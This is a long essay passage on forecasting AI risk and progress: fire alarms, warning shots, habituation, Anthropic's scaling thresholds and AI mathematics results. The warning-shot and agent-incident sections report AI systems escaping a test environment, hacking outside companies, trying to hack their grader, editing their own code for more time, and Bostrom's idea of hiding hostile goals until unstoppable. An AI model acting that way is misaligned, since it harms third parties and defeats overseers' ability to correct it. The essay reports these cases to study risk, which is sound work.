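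Grace suggests that one reason people stay in a room is that walking out looks like a bid for others to follow, and it is humiliating when nobody does. One way to test this is to have people say "I'm just an unreasonably cautious person" on the way out. That should make leaving harder for someone who fears looking timid, but easier for someone who fears seeming to give orders. Grace's intuition is that it would make leaving easier.

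She also considers that groups may be calmer because they are right. Three people have more information than one, and in these experiments there was never any real danger. She guesses that groups lean towards too little caution overall, but not in every case.

Most of her historical cases lack a single turning point. Besides the ozone layer and recombinant DNA, she considers the bombing of Hiroshima, which comes closest to an alarm that the whole world heard. But it was unclear what anyone should do in response. Japan had not surrendered three days later, when the United States bombed Nagasaki.

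Grace lists sixteen remedies, many of which don't require people to agree about the risk first. It is easier for five people in a small room to discover that they are all worried than for five hundred in an auditorium. The host of a crowded party during an epidemic can put the drinks outside, so that nervous guests have another reason to go out. Individuals can write down what would make them act, so that they notice if their standards slip. A company could appoint the equivalent of a fire warden, with the authority to make people stop work on a project.

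### Warning shots

A warning shot is a limited harm or near miss that shows a larger danger before it arrives. For an incident to warn of losing control of AI, the system must have done something nobody wanted, for a reason that would still apply if it were more capable. A navigation app that sends a driver into a lake doesn't qualify, because a better map would fix the problem. People who can do something about the danger must also learn of the incident in time to act.

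The main argument that such warnings will come is that companies run their systems so many times that even rare misbehavior would happen often. If a system tried something forbidden in one task in a million, a billion tasks would produce about a thousand attempts. Early systems should also be clumsy enough to get caught. On this view, small failures should greatly outnumber large ones and mostly come before them.

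The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the best-known reason to doubt this in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. An AI whose goals conflict with its makers' goals has a reason to behave well while it is weak, because they could still correct it or switch it off. It would turn against them only once they could no longer stop it. Bostrom calls this a "treacherous turn". If he is right, a safe system and a patient, dangerous one are about equally likely to behave well, so the likelihood ratio for good behaviour is close to 1.

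The disagreement is largely about whether AI systems will develop goals their makers don't share before they can hide them. If so, there should be plenty of warnings, but if they learn to hide such goals first, there may be none. Fast progress also reduces the number of warnings, because less time passes between a system too weak to do much harm and one too strong to stop.

Warnings may also come but persuade no one. In a 2024 post, Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research asked whether catching an AI trying to escape would convince its developer to stop using it, and thought it might well not. People who already expected AI to scheme would take the attempt as proof, while others could attribute it to confusion or to stories in the training data. Developers may also fix the behaviour they caught and conclude that the danger has passed. But training a model not to misbehave visibly could either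 remove the misbehaviour or only make it harder to see, and a few months without incidents would not show which had happened.

### Habituation

In *Sakana, Strawberry, and Scary AI* (2024), the blogger Scott Alexander argued that people explain away each sign they once feared as soon as it arrives. In one incident he discussed, a research system built by the Japanese company Sakana edited its own code to give itself more time. In the other, OpenAI's o1 model was taking a hacking test that turned out to be broken, and it got the answer by getting into the software running the test.

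Alexander argued that if people around 2010 had been asked what a dangerous AI would do, they would have given similar examples: it would lie to its users, tamper with its own code or hack its way out of a test. By 2024 AI systems had done all of these things in some form, but few people were alarmed, because each case had a dull explanation. He saw the same pattern in arguments about intelligence. People would name a task they thought only a truly intelligent machine could do, and when a machine did it, they decided that the task didn't require intelligence after all.

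The dull explanations were often correct. For example, somebody had set up the o1 test badly. But every event has a specific cause, so people can always find an explanation like this, and finding one doesn't make the event harmless.

Dismissing weak signs of danger one at a time can leave a person's estimate of the danger far too low. Suppose someone gives a 2% chance that current methods produce dangerous AI, and then sees ten independent signs, each 1.5 times as likely if the methods do produce it as if they don't. By Bayes' rule, any one sign would raise the 2% only to about 3%. But together the ten signs have a likelihood ratio of 1.5¹⁰, or about 58, which should raise the estimate to 54%, while someone who dismissed each sign would still be at 2%.

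That assumes the signs are independent. If all ten come from one flaw in how companies reward models during training, they are closer to one sign than to ten.

It is also sometimes right to stop being impressed by an AI achievement after it happens. When a narrow program beat the world chess champion, people who thought that only a general intelligence could play excellent chess learned that chess doesn't require one. Whether people can reasonably dismiss a sign in this way depends on whether its absence used to reassure them. Anyone who felt reassured in 2015 because no AI had ever broken out of a test environment has to give up that reassurance now, even if each break-out has an innocent explanation.

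People get used to new abilities too. In October 2025, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and his co-authors Clare and Prunkl had to update an international safety report after nine months. In *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, they wrote that abilities that would have startled people a year earlier had become "footnotes in product updates", which made it hard to judge how fast AI was improving. In those nine months, the best score on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from over 100 fields, had risen from about 5% to about 25%.

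### Alarms built in advance

If people explain away signs of danger when they arrive, one answer is to decide beforehand which signs will count. Grace recommends choosing a measurement that leaves little to personal judgement, getting people with authority to agree on what it means and what to do about it, and publishing how far away the threshold is.

Anthropic had something like this in mind when it published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea with METR, explains in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) how the policy was meant to work. If a company has said that it isn't safe to train a model with a certain ability until certain protections are in place, its staff have a strong reason to put them in place quickly.

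One of the company's thresholds concerns AI that does AI research. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect in July, the company can reach it in two ways. One is to have models that could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The other is "dramatic acceleration", which has three conditions:

- Anthropic observes or expects AI capabilities to improve at twice the baseline rate. The baseline is progress without significant help from AI, and the new rate must be double both what Anthropic would expect on that basis and the fastest it has seen over at least three generations of models.
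- The automation of research is plausibly responsible for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to more staff or computing power.
- If the trend continues, it seems likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

Doubling the rate means making two years of normal progress in one. Suppose that in a normal year computing power triples and algorithms become three times as efficient, a ninefold gain overall. Gains multiply from year to year, so doubling the rate gives a gain of 9 × 9, or 81-fold, in one year.

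This is much vaguer than a smoke detector. Somebody has to judge what Anthropic should "expect" and what is "plausible", and that person can worry about looking foolish like anyone else.

The company also writes the rules, and it has changed them. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* (2024) quotes the October 2024 version, in which the acceleration threshold depended on the effective training compute of the world's most capable model, with no mention of capabilities in general. In 2023 Anthropic had promised to define its fourth safety level by the time it reached the third. According to Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* (2025), it released Claude Opus 4 under the third level in May 2025 without the detailed "warning sign evaluations" it had promised. Anthropic replied that it had revised that part of the policy in 2024 and that its current version defined capability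 thresholds for the fourth level.

The biggest change came in February 2026. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the old policy included a commitment to pause. The new one separates what Anthropic plans to do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry, and the company will not commit to the recommendations unilaterally. Anthropic argues that if careful developers stop, careless ones will set the pace. Critics saw this as a broken promise. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) lists commitments the company abandoned, including one not to go ahead when doing so would be dangerous.

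By the summer of 2026, Anthropic had a threshold that served as an alarm, but reaching it no longer required the company to stop training more capable models. It called instead for ambitious security research, detailed logs of all critical AI development, systematic tests of the models' behaviour and published reports.

### What each account predicts

| Account | What we should see | What would count against it |
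|---|---|---|
| Gradual escalation | Concern grows over years, and individuals speak before institutions do | Concern stays flat while the evidence builds up |
| Warning shots | Opinion or policy changes sharply after an incident | Incidents change little, or a disaster comes with no incident before it |
| Habituation | People react less each time a similar sign appears | People react more each time |
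| Preset thresholds | People act soon after a measurement crosses the line, even if nothing dramatic has happened | People argue about whether it has crossed, or agree that it has and do little |

Polls can help with the first three, but pollsters rarely ask the same question twice, and a different wording can easily change the result by ten points.

### ChatGPT and the 2023 statement

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Specialists who had been using the company's earlier language models learned fairly little from it about what AI could do, while most other people learned a great deal. It gave them evidence that powerful AI was nearer than they had thought, but much less evidence about whether such AI would be dangerous.

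In Grace and colleagues' surveys of researchers, the median forecast for when machines would outperform humans at every task moved from 2060 in summer 2022 to 2047 in autumn 2023. ChatGPT came out between the two surveys, but so did GPT-4, a much stronger model, so we can't attribute the whole change to ChatGPT.

The public became worried more slowly. Pew Research Center asks Americans whether they are more concerned or more excited about AI in daily life. The share who were more concerned was 37% in 2021 and 38% in mid-December 2022, two weeks after ChatGPT came out, but it rose to 52% by August 2023. This roughly fits Grace's model, though the rise was a bit faster than the model would predict.

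Then it stopped rising. The figure was 50% in 2025, according to Daily Kos' *Where do people fit into an AI future?* (2025), even though AI had improved enormously in the meantime. That looks like habituation, but perhaps about the same number of people were worried and some of them had become more so. Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development* (2025) put the share of voters who were very or extremely worried about AI at 63%, up seven points in two years.

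In May 2023, hundreds of AI scientists and executives signed a one-sentence statement, organised by the Center for AI Safety, that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, Bengio, Amodei and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The statement contained no data or dates. A reader could take the agreement of so many well-informed people as evidence that AI was dangerous, but it gave almost no information about when the danger would arrive. The statement's main effect was probably to make the subject respectable, since a civil servant who raised it in June 2023 could point to a list of famous names.

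People who worked in technology seem to have needed that cover most, while ordinary voters apparently worried without it. Vox's *What normal Americans — not AI companies — want for AI* (2023), published in August, recalled that calling for AI to slow down had been "practically taboo" in the industry five months earlier. In a YouGov poll that August, 72% of American voters wanted to slow AI down and 8% wanted to speed it up. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, noticed how far elite and popular opinion had diverged.

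Speaking up later became harder again, so the history isn't one of simple, gradual escalation. In a January 2026 essay, Amodei wrote that "doomerism" had peaked in 2023 and 2024 and that talk had since turned to AI's opportunities. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), he added that fashion doesn't affect the technology, and that real danger was considerably closer in 2026 than in 2023. Zvi, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, accused Amodei of making the problem worse by describing people more worried than himself as quasi-religious. Both could be right. A chief executive who warns about AI while mocking other people's warnings makes it safer for others to express as much concern as he does, but riskier to express more.

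The public's preference had hardly changed in the meantime. The Daily Beast's *Americans Want Companies to Pump the Brakes on AI* (2025) reported a May 2025 Axios Harris poll in which 77% of Americans said companies should get AI right even if that meant slower progress. A question worded like that is easy to agree with, but if the polls are even roughly right, it was mainly the industry that lost interest.

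### The agent incidents of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI acknowledged that its AI agents had broken out of a testing environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Pointer (2026) reports in *Poll Finds 64 Percent Of Americans Say AI Is Developing Too Fast* that agents from major technology firms also breached the websites of other companies, research institutions and several government agencies that year.

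The Hugging Face incident meets most of the conditions for a warning shot. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, describes a swarm of agents that attacked targets unrelated to their task without being told to. Some sacrificed themselves for the success of the group. They also tried to hack the program grading them. Nobody was hurt and the damage was small, so people could learn from it.

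The incident was some evidence that powerful AI was near, since the agents had coordinated a real attack, and stronger evidence that AI was dangerous. Amodei argued that a more capable swarm with a similar level of misalignment could have caused a catastrophe. He feared that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm might be able to take over much of the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

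That argument assumes the misalignment will stay about the same as capability grows. Someone who expects more capable models to better understand what people want could accept every fact about the incident and still reject the forecast. Similar, less severe incidents had happened at other companies, including Anthropic, which makes it harder to blame the incident on one firm's carelessness.

Amodei expected people to dismiss the incident, and some accounts did become milder as they spread. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* (2026) described an agent misbehaving in a joint project between OpenAI and Hugging Face. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* (2026) called the incident an experiment. A reader of either article might not realise that one company's software had broken into another company.

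However, the people in charge did not dismiss it. In September, after a summer of incidents, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns. This is hard to reconcile with a strong version of habituation. What the agents did in 2026 was similar in kind to the o1 episode that Alexander discussed in 2024, yet people reacted far more strongly. The agents also did more damage, and did it to outsiders, so people were not just seeing the same sign again. They may get used to curiosities more easily than to break-ins.

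In mid-September, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, and even more worried that people would use AI to harm others. A single poll taken after the incidents can't show how much of that worry they caused.

### The call to slow down

Amodei published his call for a slowdown on 12 September 2026. His reasons were the Hugging Face incident and a drastic speed-up in AI progress since the summer, which he attributed mainly to AI helping to build its successors. He wanted companies to give outside evaluators the same access as employees, then to agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress within democratic countries, and finally to seek agreement with authoritarian ones.

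Individuals had spoken first, as Grace's model would predict. Days earlier, Anthropic researchers had warned publicly that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade, according to Mint's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains why we must slow the pace* (2026). Amodei's own position had changed gradually. In January he warned against both doom and complacency, and in June he published *Policy on the AI Exponential*, which compares political institutions to Treebeard, Tolkien's talking tree, who is wise but very slow.

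He did not think he should have spoken sooner. He thought a pause made little sense in 2023 because models were then too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently in the world, so researchers could not have used the extra time to study those problems. If so, at least part of his earlier silence came from his judgement of the evidence rather than from embarrassment, though an outsider could not have told which.

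Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, agreed that AI companies needed to pace themselves and promised to let in independent evaluators. He added that this had been a primary topic of discussion at OpenAI in recent weeks. It seems that people at two rival companies had been privately discussing the same worry, and one of them had to speak publicly first. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, replied, "Dario is right." Outlook India pointed out that neither man had endorsed the whole plan.

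The call was some evidence that powerful AI was near, because Amodei could see research that outsiders couldn't. It was weaker evidence of danger, since he was mostly interpreting an incident that was already public. Above all, it made speaking out safer for employees, because after September anyone at these companies who said that AI was moving too fast would be agreeing with their boss.

People who feel safe talking about AI's dangers can still disagree about what to do. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reported that President Trump opposed slowing down because he thought China would gain an advantage. He disagreed about policy and was not too embarrassed to mention the danger, so common knowledge that worrying is respectable would not change his position. Many voters were torn over the same question. In the CBS poll, most people wanted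 AI development to slow down, and most also thought the United States had to develop AI faster than China.

There is also little sign that the call changed public opinion. In a poll by the Associated Press and NORC at the end of September, 64% of Americans said AI was developing too fast. Three years earlier, 72% of voters had wanted to slow it down. The questions were different, so these figures don't show that concern fell, but a true fire alarm should have produced a larger change in opinion.

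Amodei's evaluators are a little like Grace's fire wardens, but they have less power. They would report incidents and check whether a company kept its safety commitments, while Grace's warden could tell people to stop.

### After the threshold

In August 2026, Anthropic reported that its research had sped up by less than a factor of two, which put it below the threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, called it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed that threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, reports that METR used Anthropic's private figures to calculate a speed-up of 1.97. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations still leaned towards thinking that the company had not crossed the threshold by July. But Zvi reported that Ajeya Cotra, also at METR,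 thought Anthropic appeared to have crossed it by the time METR published its findings.

No measurement of AI progress is precise enough to tell 1.97 from 2. The range around METR's later estimate included both. People had set a sharp threshold in advance to avoid an argument, but they had it anyway because the uncertainty was much wider than the gap between the two numbers.

Anthropic settled the matter itself as it prepared to sell shares to the public. On 2 November, it told investors in a revised prospectus that it might "imminently" reach the threshold. On 9 November, it said that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, probably did not meet the threshold. The next day, it told investors that it had reached the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. The last two statements are compatible because only the first is limited to a single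 model, while the second is about where the research is heading.

It makes sense to count expectations because a speed-up appears in test scores only after the research behind it is finished, and Anthropic admitted in the prospectus that it had missed such a speed-up before. But an alarm that depends on a forecast is hard for outsiders to check. Anthropic did not say which future models it had in mind or how much acceleration it expected from them.

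The alarm was also very quiet. Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page, and the company said it was still "evaluating the implications". Grace wanted people to agree beforehand on what to do when the alarm went off. Anthropic did have a list of plans, but nobody outside the company could see it stop anything.

Some slowing followed at the end of the month. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei proposed laws that would include limits on how fast AI can improve itself, but called a complete stop infeasible and undesirable. Dima (2026) reports in *Pariul riscant al Anthropic în plină cursă globală pentru inteligența artificială* that Anthropic would also add six weeks of preparation before training each new model, at least until January, and had moved more than 100 employees to security, compliance and safeguards. After training a model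 that advanced the frontier, the company would wait 14 days before using it to improve later ones.

In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026), the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström considers the 14 days almost negligible. He had earlier compared AI companies to someone driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and Amodei to someone suggesting they slow to 50. He now thinks 85 is closer to what Amodei is suggesting, and that the only sensible thing is to stop the car. He supposes, for the sake of argument, that AI needs six more generations to reach a critical level. Waiting 14 days for each would add 12 weeks in total.

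The threshold may not have caused even this much. Amodei had been calling for a slower pace since September, two months before Anthropic decided it had reached the threshold, so he might have done the same without one. Still, it may have made the decision easier to defend to new shareholders, who had read about the threshold before buying shares.

Anthropic's announcement is evidence that powerful AI is near, but only weak evidence about whether it is dangerous. Anyone who had already updated their forecast on METR's findings on 5 November should have changed it only slightly on the 10th, because the findings and the announcement rest largely on the same internal data. The new information was that Anthropic expected the acceleration to continue and was willing to put this in a prospectus. Companies can get into trouble for leaving a risk out of a prospectus, so their lawyers tend to include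 every risk they can think of, which makes the warning somewhat less informative than it sounds.

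## What one surprising result shows

Few forecasters will see the internal data behind that prospectus, so they work mostly from public results. Occasionally, one of these results arrives years before almost anyone expected it. AI may then be further along than people thought, or the task may have been easier than they thought. Faster progress is a good reason to shorten a timeline and an easy task mostly isn't, but forecasters can't tell from the headline which explanation is right.

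### Deep Blue and AlphaGo

In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, using custom chips that searched about 200 million positions a second and rules for scoring positions that its designers had largely tuned by hand. Hardly any of that was useful outside chess, although some people had expected that beating the champion would require real progress towards general intelligence. In his fire-alarm essay, Yudkowsky argues that people learned a little about AI from the match, and more about how easy chess is for a machine.

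Yudkowsky drew nearly the opposite conclusion from AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. AlphaGo combined a search through possible moves with neural networks trained on human games and games against itself. DeepMind had adapted these techniques to Go, but they were fairly general, so he took the win as a sign that existing methods would go further towards generality than he had expected. He also lowered his opinion of the human brain. If people had a special way of learning that machines couldn't easily match, he would have expected it to show up in Go.

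Within two months of the essay, DeepMind announced AlphaZero, which taught itself Go, chess and the Japanese game shogi with a single method. That supports Yudkowsky's reading of AlphaGo, and Deep Blue never led to anything similar. But AlphaZero didn't show how many years away AGI was. Yudkowsky remarked that if we had watched a thousand Earths reach this point, we might know whether a Go victory reliably comes ten years before AGI, but we have watched only one.

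He also argues that the earliest impressive feats are especially likely to mislead, because the tasks AI does first tend to be the ones whose difficulty people overestimated most. Suppose ten tasks all seem to need an ability of 100 on some scale, but actually need anything from 40 to 160. When AI reaches 40, it can do the easiest one, and people who thought that task needed 100 conclude that AI is much more capable than it is. Similarly, the winning bidder in an auction is often the one who overestimated the value most.

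This is a good reason to discount one early success, but it gets weaker as AI does more of the tasks on the list. Once AI has done nine of the ten, its ability must be near the top of the range, even if people found a reason to call each of the nine easy.

### A worked example

Suppose a forecaster gives a 30% chance that AI progress is fast and, independently, a 30% chance that some famous task is easier than it looks. Then an AI system does the task. The forecaster thinks the chance of this was 80% if both are true, 40% if only one is, and 2% if neither is.

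| Progress | Task | Prior | Chance of the result | Prior × chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | Easy | 9% | 0.8 | 7.2% |
| Fast | Hard | 21% | 0.4 | 8.4% |
| Slow | Easy | 21% | 0.4 | 8.4% |
| Slow | Hard | 49% | 0.02 | 1.0% |

The last column adds up to about 25%, which is the overall probability of the result. Fast progress accounts for 15.6 of those 25 points, so its probability rises from 30% to about 62%. The probability that the task was easy rises by the same amount, because the example uses the same numbers for both explanations.

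Now suppose experts study the system and find that the task was easy. Only the two "easy" rows remain, and the probability of fast progress falls to 7.2 ÷ (7.2 + 8.4), or about 46%. The task's easiness explains only part of the surprise, because the forecaster still thinks that AI was twice as likely to do an easy task if progress was fast. Deep Blue was probably a more extreme case. If a task is so easy that slow progress would have been just as likely to produce the result, the forecaster should go back to 30%.

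If the experts find instead that the task was as hard as it looked, the probability of fast progress rises to about 90%. So a forecaster at 62% should expect an investigation to change that estimate a good deal, but can't know in which direction. The estimate has a 62% chance of falling to 46% and a 38% chance of rising to 90%, which average out to 62%.

### What looking at the method can settle

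People could tell from Deep Blue's design that its methods would not carry over to much besides chess. A modern language model's design reveals less, because the same model can write poems, computer code and proofs. To judge how widely the methods behind a surprising result apply, people have to look at the solution and how the model reached it.

In October 2026 an OpenAI model proved the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker statement that mathematicians saw as a step towards the full Riemann hypothesis. Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics' greatest challenge* quotes the Oxford mathematician Jonathan Keating, who found that this proof used many ideas people had already toyed with but never managed to combine. His first impression of November's proof of the full hypothesis was that it used something "completely different". In the worked example, the familiar ideas are a reason to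 move from 62% towards 46%, while new ones would be a reason to move towards 90%.

A problem isn't necessarily trivial just because familiar ideas can solve it, though. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved the mathematician Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs in a set of points can be exactly one unit apart. Yang-Hui He (2026) explains in *Calabi-Yau at 50* that the model borrowed methods from algebraic number theory that specialists in this kind of problem didn't usually use. The problem was easier with those methods than it looked, but for eighty years nobody had thought to apply them.

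Forecasters should also ask how much people helped the AI. Alpöge says he guided Claude to a simpler setting where two ideas could be combined, before Claude "began to leave me in awe". His proof is therefore better evidence that AI can carry out very difficult mathematics than that it can choose a promising approach by itself.

What a result shows also depends on what the model saw in training. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that a model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, another of the Millennium Prize problems, which asks whether the equations for a moving fluid can break down. Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University had been working on closely related problems for nearly a year, partly with OpenAI's coding tool. According to The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026), OpenAI said that neither its researchers nor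 its agents saw the two mathematicians' work before it was public. But it couldn't rule out that data from the pair's use of its products, with identifying details removed, had helped to improve its models. If the model had learned something useful from their drafts, the result would show a little less about what AI can do unaided.

These investigations can take months. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that Alpöge's work with Claude ran to more than 250,000 pages. Computers can confirm that every step of such a proof is valid long before anybody understands why it works. UA.News' *Clay Institute has not decided on $1m Riemann hypothesis prize* cites the mathematician James Maynard as saying that people don't yet fully understand the Navier–Stokes proof either. In the meantime, a forecaster has to rely on something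 like the 62%.

Hindsight is also a problem, because almost any solution looks easier once somebody has found it. One contributor to *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (2026) bet in May that AI would soon solve many problems that people would find "hard to explain away as easier than expected with hindsight". The best protection is to have experts rate a problem's difficulty before anyone knows the answer.

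### The problems that did not fall

News about AI is mostly about successes. A company that tries its model on ten famous problems and solves one will announce that one, and few journalists will write about the nine it didn't solve.

This can greatly change the size of an update. Using the numbers from the worked example, suppose a company tries ten problems whose difficulties are independent. Each has a 52% chance of being solved if progress is fast and a 13% chance if it is slow. At least one is then almost certain to be solved if progress is fast, but the chance is still 76% if progress is slow. Someone who hears only that AI has solved a famous problem should therefore use a likelihood ratio of about 1.3, which raises the probability of fast progress from 30% to 36%. If the company had named the problem in advance as its only target, the same success would have raised it to 62%.

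Suppose the forecaster learns that the other nine problems all remained unsolved. The probability of fast progress would drop below 1%, because on these numbers about half of them should have been solved if progress were fast. Real likelihoods are much less certain, but the failures can clearly outweigh the success that made the news.

Researchers have started to publish the number of problems attempted as well as the number solved. Yang-Hui He gives most of these figures, as they stood in September 2026:

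| List of problems | AI result |
|---|---|
| Open problems collected from Erdős's work | 13 of about 700 solved by two systems |
| Problems given to DeepMind's AlphaEvolve | Progress on 23 of 67 |
| Epoch AI's list of open research problems | 10 of 49 solved, half of them by people working with AI |
| First Proof | 6 of 10 solved by Google's Gemini |
| The six open Millennium problems, tried by OpenAI | 1 of 6 solved (The Pioneer) |

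AI's success rate looks higher in published papers. *The Gold Rush in AI4Math* (2026) reviewed papers in which AI had done a substantial part of the work and found 717 records of named open problems. Of these, 103 were still open and 93 were partly solved, so up to 73% were fully solved. The figure was 20% on Epoch AI's list, whose organisers chose the problems beforehand. The two sets of problems differ, but much of the gap is probably due to selection, since people who try a problem with AI and make no progress seldom write a paper about it.

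First Proof is perhaps the best design of the five. *AI and humanity's long conversation* (2026) explains that mathematicians submit statements from their own unpublished work, with proofs and notes on how hard they seemed, and that each AI system gets one attempt. The model can't have read the answer, and its developer can't quietly try a hundred problems and report the best. However, First Proof hasn't been running long enough to show a trend.

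Failures also need interpreting. In September, OpenAI's model failed to solve five of the Millennium problems, despite running as many as 10,000 agents at a time for about 88 hours. That was weak evidence of slow progress, since few people expected even an excellent system to solve any of them in a week. Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, said, "We didn't expect it to solve any." One of the five was the Riemann hypothesis, which Alpöge and Claude proved about ten weeks later.

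### The Olympiad bet

Two people can avoid the selection problem by naming an event in advance and both giving it a probability. Yudkowsky did this with Paul Christiano, a researcher who helped develop methods for training AI from human feedback. In late 2021 they argued about whether AI would improve smoothly, as Christiano expected, or in sudden jumps, as Yudkowsky thought more likely. They had trouble finding near-term predictions they disagreed on.

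Christiano and Yudkowsky agreed to forecast whether an AI could win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading mathematics contest for school students. The AI had to be built before one of the contests from 2022 to 2025 and be able to win gold there under the normal time limits. In February 2022 Christiano published their probabilities, which were below 8% for him and above 16% for Yudkowsky.

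In 2024, DeepMind's systems scored 28 out of 42 points, enough for a silver medal, but they took longer than the contest allows on some problems. In July 2025, DeepMind and OpenAI each reported a score of 35 within the time limits, just enough for gold, which meant that Yudkowsky had won.

The likelihood ratio in Yudkowsky's favour is 16% divided by 8%, or 2, and perhaps slightly more because both men gave limits rather than exact figures. Someone who had thought their two views equally likely should have raised the probability of Yudkowsky's to 67%. He would have had to win four independent bets like this in total to raise it to 94%.

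The way AI reached gold suggests that even 67% may be too high. AI went from silver to gold in a year, as one would expect from Christiano's picture of gradual improvement. Christiano had also put the chance of an AI solving a contest's hardest problem at about 4%, and both companies' systems missed the hardest one in 2025. Yudkowsky gave no figure for that, so the miss can't count for or against him.

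The bet provides more evidence about the speed of progress than about which man was right. Yudkowsky and Christiano both thought a gold medal by 2025 was unlikely. Someone who had given it a 50% chance would have beaten Yudkowsky by a factor of up to 3, a wider margin than Yudkowsky's over Christiano.

### Mathematics in 2026

An Olympiad problem has a known solution that a gifted teenager can find in a few hours, so a gold medal left it unclear whether AI could do new mathematics. By August 2026 it clearly could. Besides the unit distance result, AI had found a counterexample in three or more dimensions to the Jacobian conjecture, a well-known problem about polynomials, and had answered a roughly eighty-year-old open question about the geometry of the six-dimensional sphere.

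Bigger results followed. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, published on 8 September 2026, came with a computer-checkable proof that the equations can break down in finite time. Understanding AI reports that about a month later OpenAI released 706 significant results at once, an event mathematicians call "The Drop". On 20 November, the same day as the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, Alpöge and Buckmaster announced a stronger solution to the Navier–Stokes problem.

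Hardly any forecaster came close to predicting when AI would solve a major open problem, such as a Millennium problem. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, cites a December 2024 survey in which the median AI researcher expected this in about 2054. It happened 21 months after the survey. Todd himself had given it a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027. Murphy and colleagues found that the median expert on the LEAP panel gave a 60% chance by 2040, even though their question would also have counted AI that only gave substantial help.

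Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that the survey's organisers invited nearly 20,000 authors from leading AI conferences and one journal, and analysed 1,580 responses. About one in ten of those invited replied, and the organisers think researchers at the leading companies were probably underrepresented because those companies now publish less. Some of the people missing from the survey may well have had better information about what was coming.

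The same researchers gave 2042 as the median date for machines doing every task better and more cheaply than people, about twelve years before they expected AI to solve a famous open problem. The two forecasts are consistent, because nobody had solved these problems, so AI could outdo every mathematician and still fail to solve them. But together they show that the researchers ranked such problems among the hardest things AI would ever do.

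That ranking was wrong. If it had been right, the results of 2026 would mean that AI could already do nearly everything else, which it plainly can't. So part of the surprise must be that the problems were easier for AI, compared with other work, than researchers thought. This doesn't show that AI progress has been slow. Both explanations can be true, as in the worked example, and the researchers were also too pessimistic about many simpler tasks.

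Even after Navier–Stokes was solved, many people expected the Riemann hypothesis to take longer. Terence Tao, one of the world's leading mathematicians, predicted in Live Science's *AI is solving 'impossible' math problems* that AI would soon work through thousands of conjectures and might solve a few quite famous ones. He was right about that, but about five weeks before Alpöge's announcement he suggested that proving the Riemann hypothesis needed something beyond current AI and might happen in 2050. Forecasters on the website Metaculus were expecting a proof in 2035, according to Zvi's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*.

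Tao's picture of a sweep also gives the best reason to discount the earlier results. If AI tries thousands of problems, it will solve some famous ones simply because they happen to suit it. Zvi argues that this explanation can't apply to the Riemann hypothesis, because people had named it in advance as a warning sign more often than any other problem. He is mostly right, but it was still one of a handful of problems whose solution would have caused a similar sensation. So a forecaster should allow for a little selection, but far less than with 706 results at once.

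People can also overreact to a result like this. In the following week, a prediction market's estimate of the chance that somebody would resolve P versus NP before 2028 rose from 5% to more than 50%. P versus NP is another Millennium problem, about whether every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve. The rise would be justified only if the Riemann proof were about 19 times as likely in a world where somebody resolves P versus NP by then as in one where nobody does. Zvi thinks the market went too far, but also that 5% had been too low.

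Even a clear result can leave a forecasting question or a prize undecided, but that doesn't change what the result shows about AI's abilities. Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem?* (2024) asks when an AI will solve one independently and have its proof published in a peer-reviewed journal. The median forecast was December 2035, from only 17 people. Alpöge worked with Claude, so his proof of the Riemann hypothesis would not count. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for each Millennium problem, had not decided by early December whether to pay for the proof, according to The Week's *What does AI's proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?*. The institute's rules date from before AI could do this kind of work.

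### Tasks that are harder to check

Mathematics suits current training methods unusually well. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model tries a problem many times and developers reward the attempts that pass an automatic check. A program such as Lean can check a proof using little computing power and almost never makes a mistake, so a company can run millions of attempts without a person reading any of them. Nobody has a comparable program for checking business plans or research agendas.

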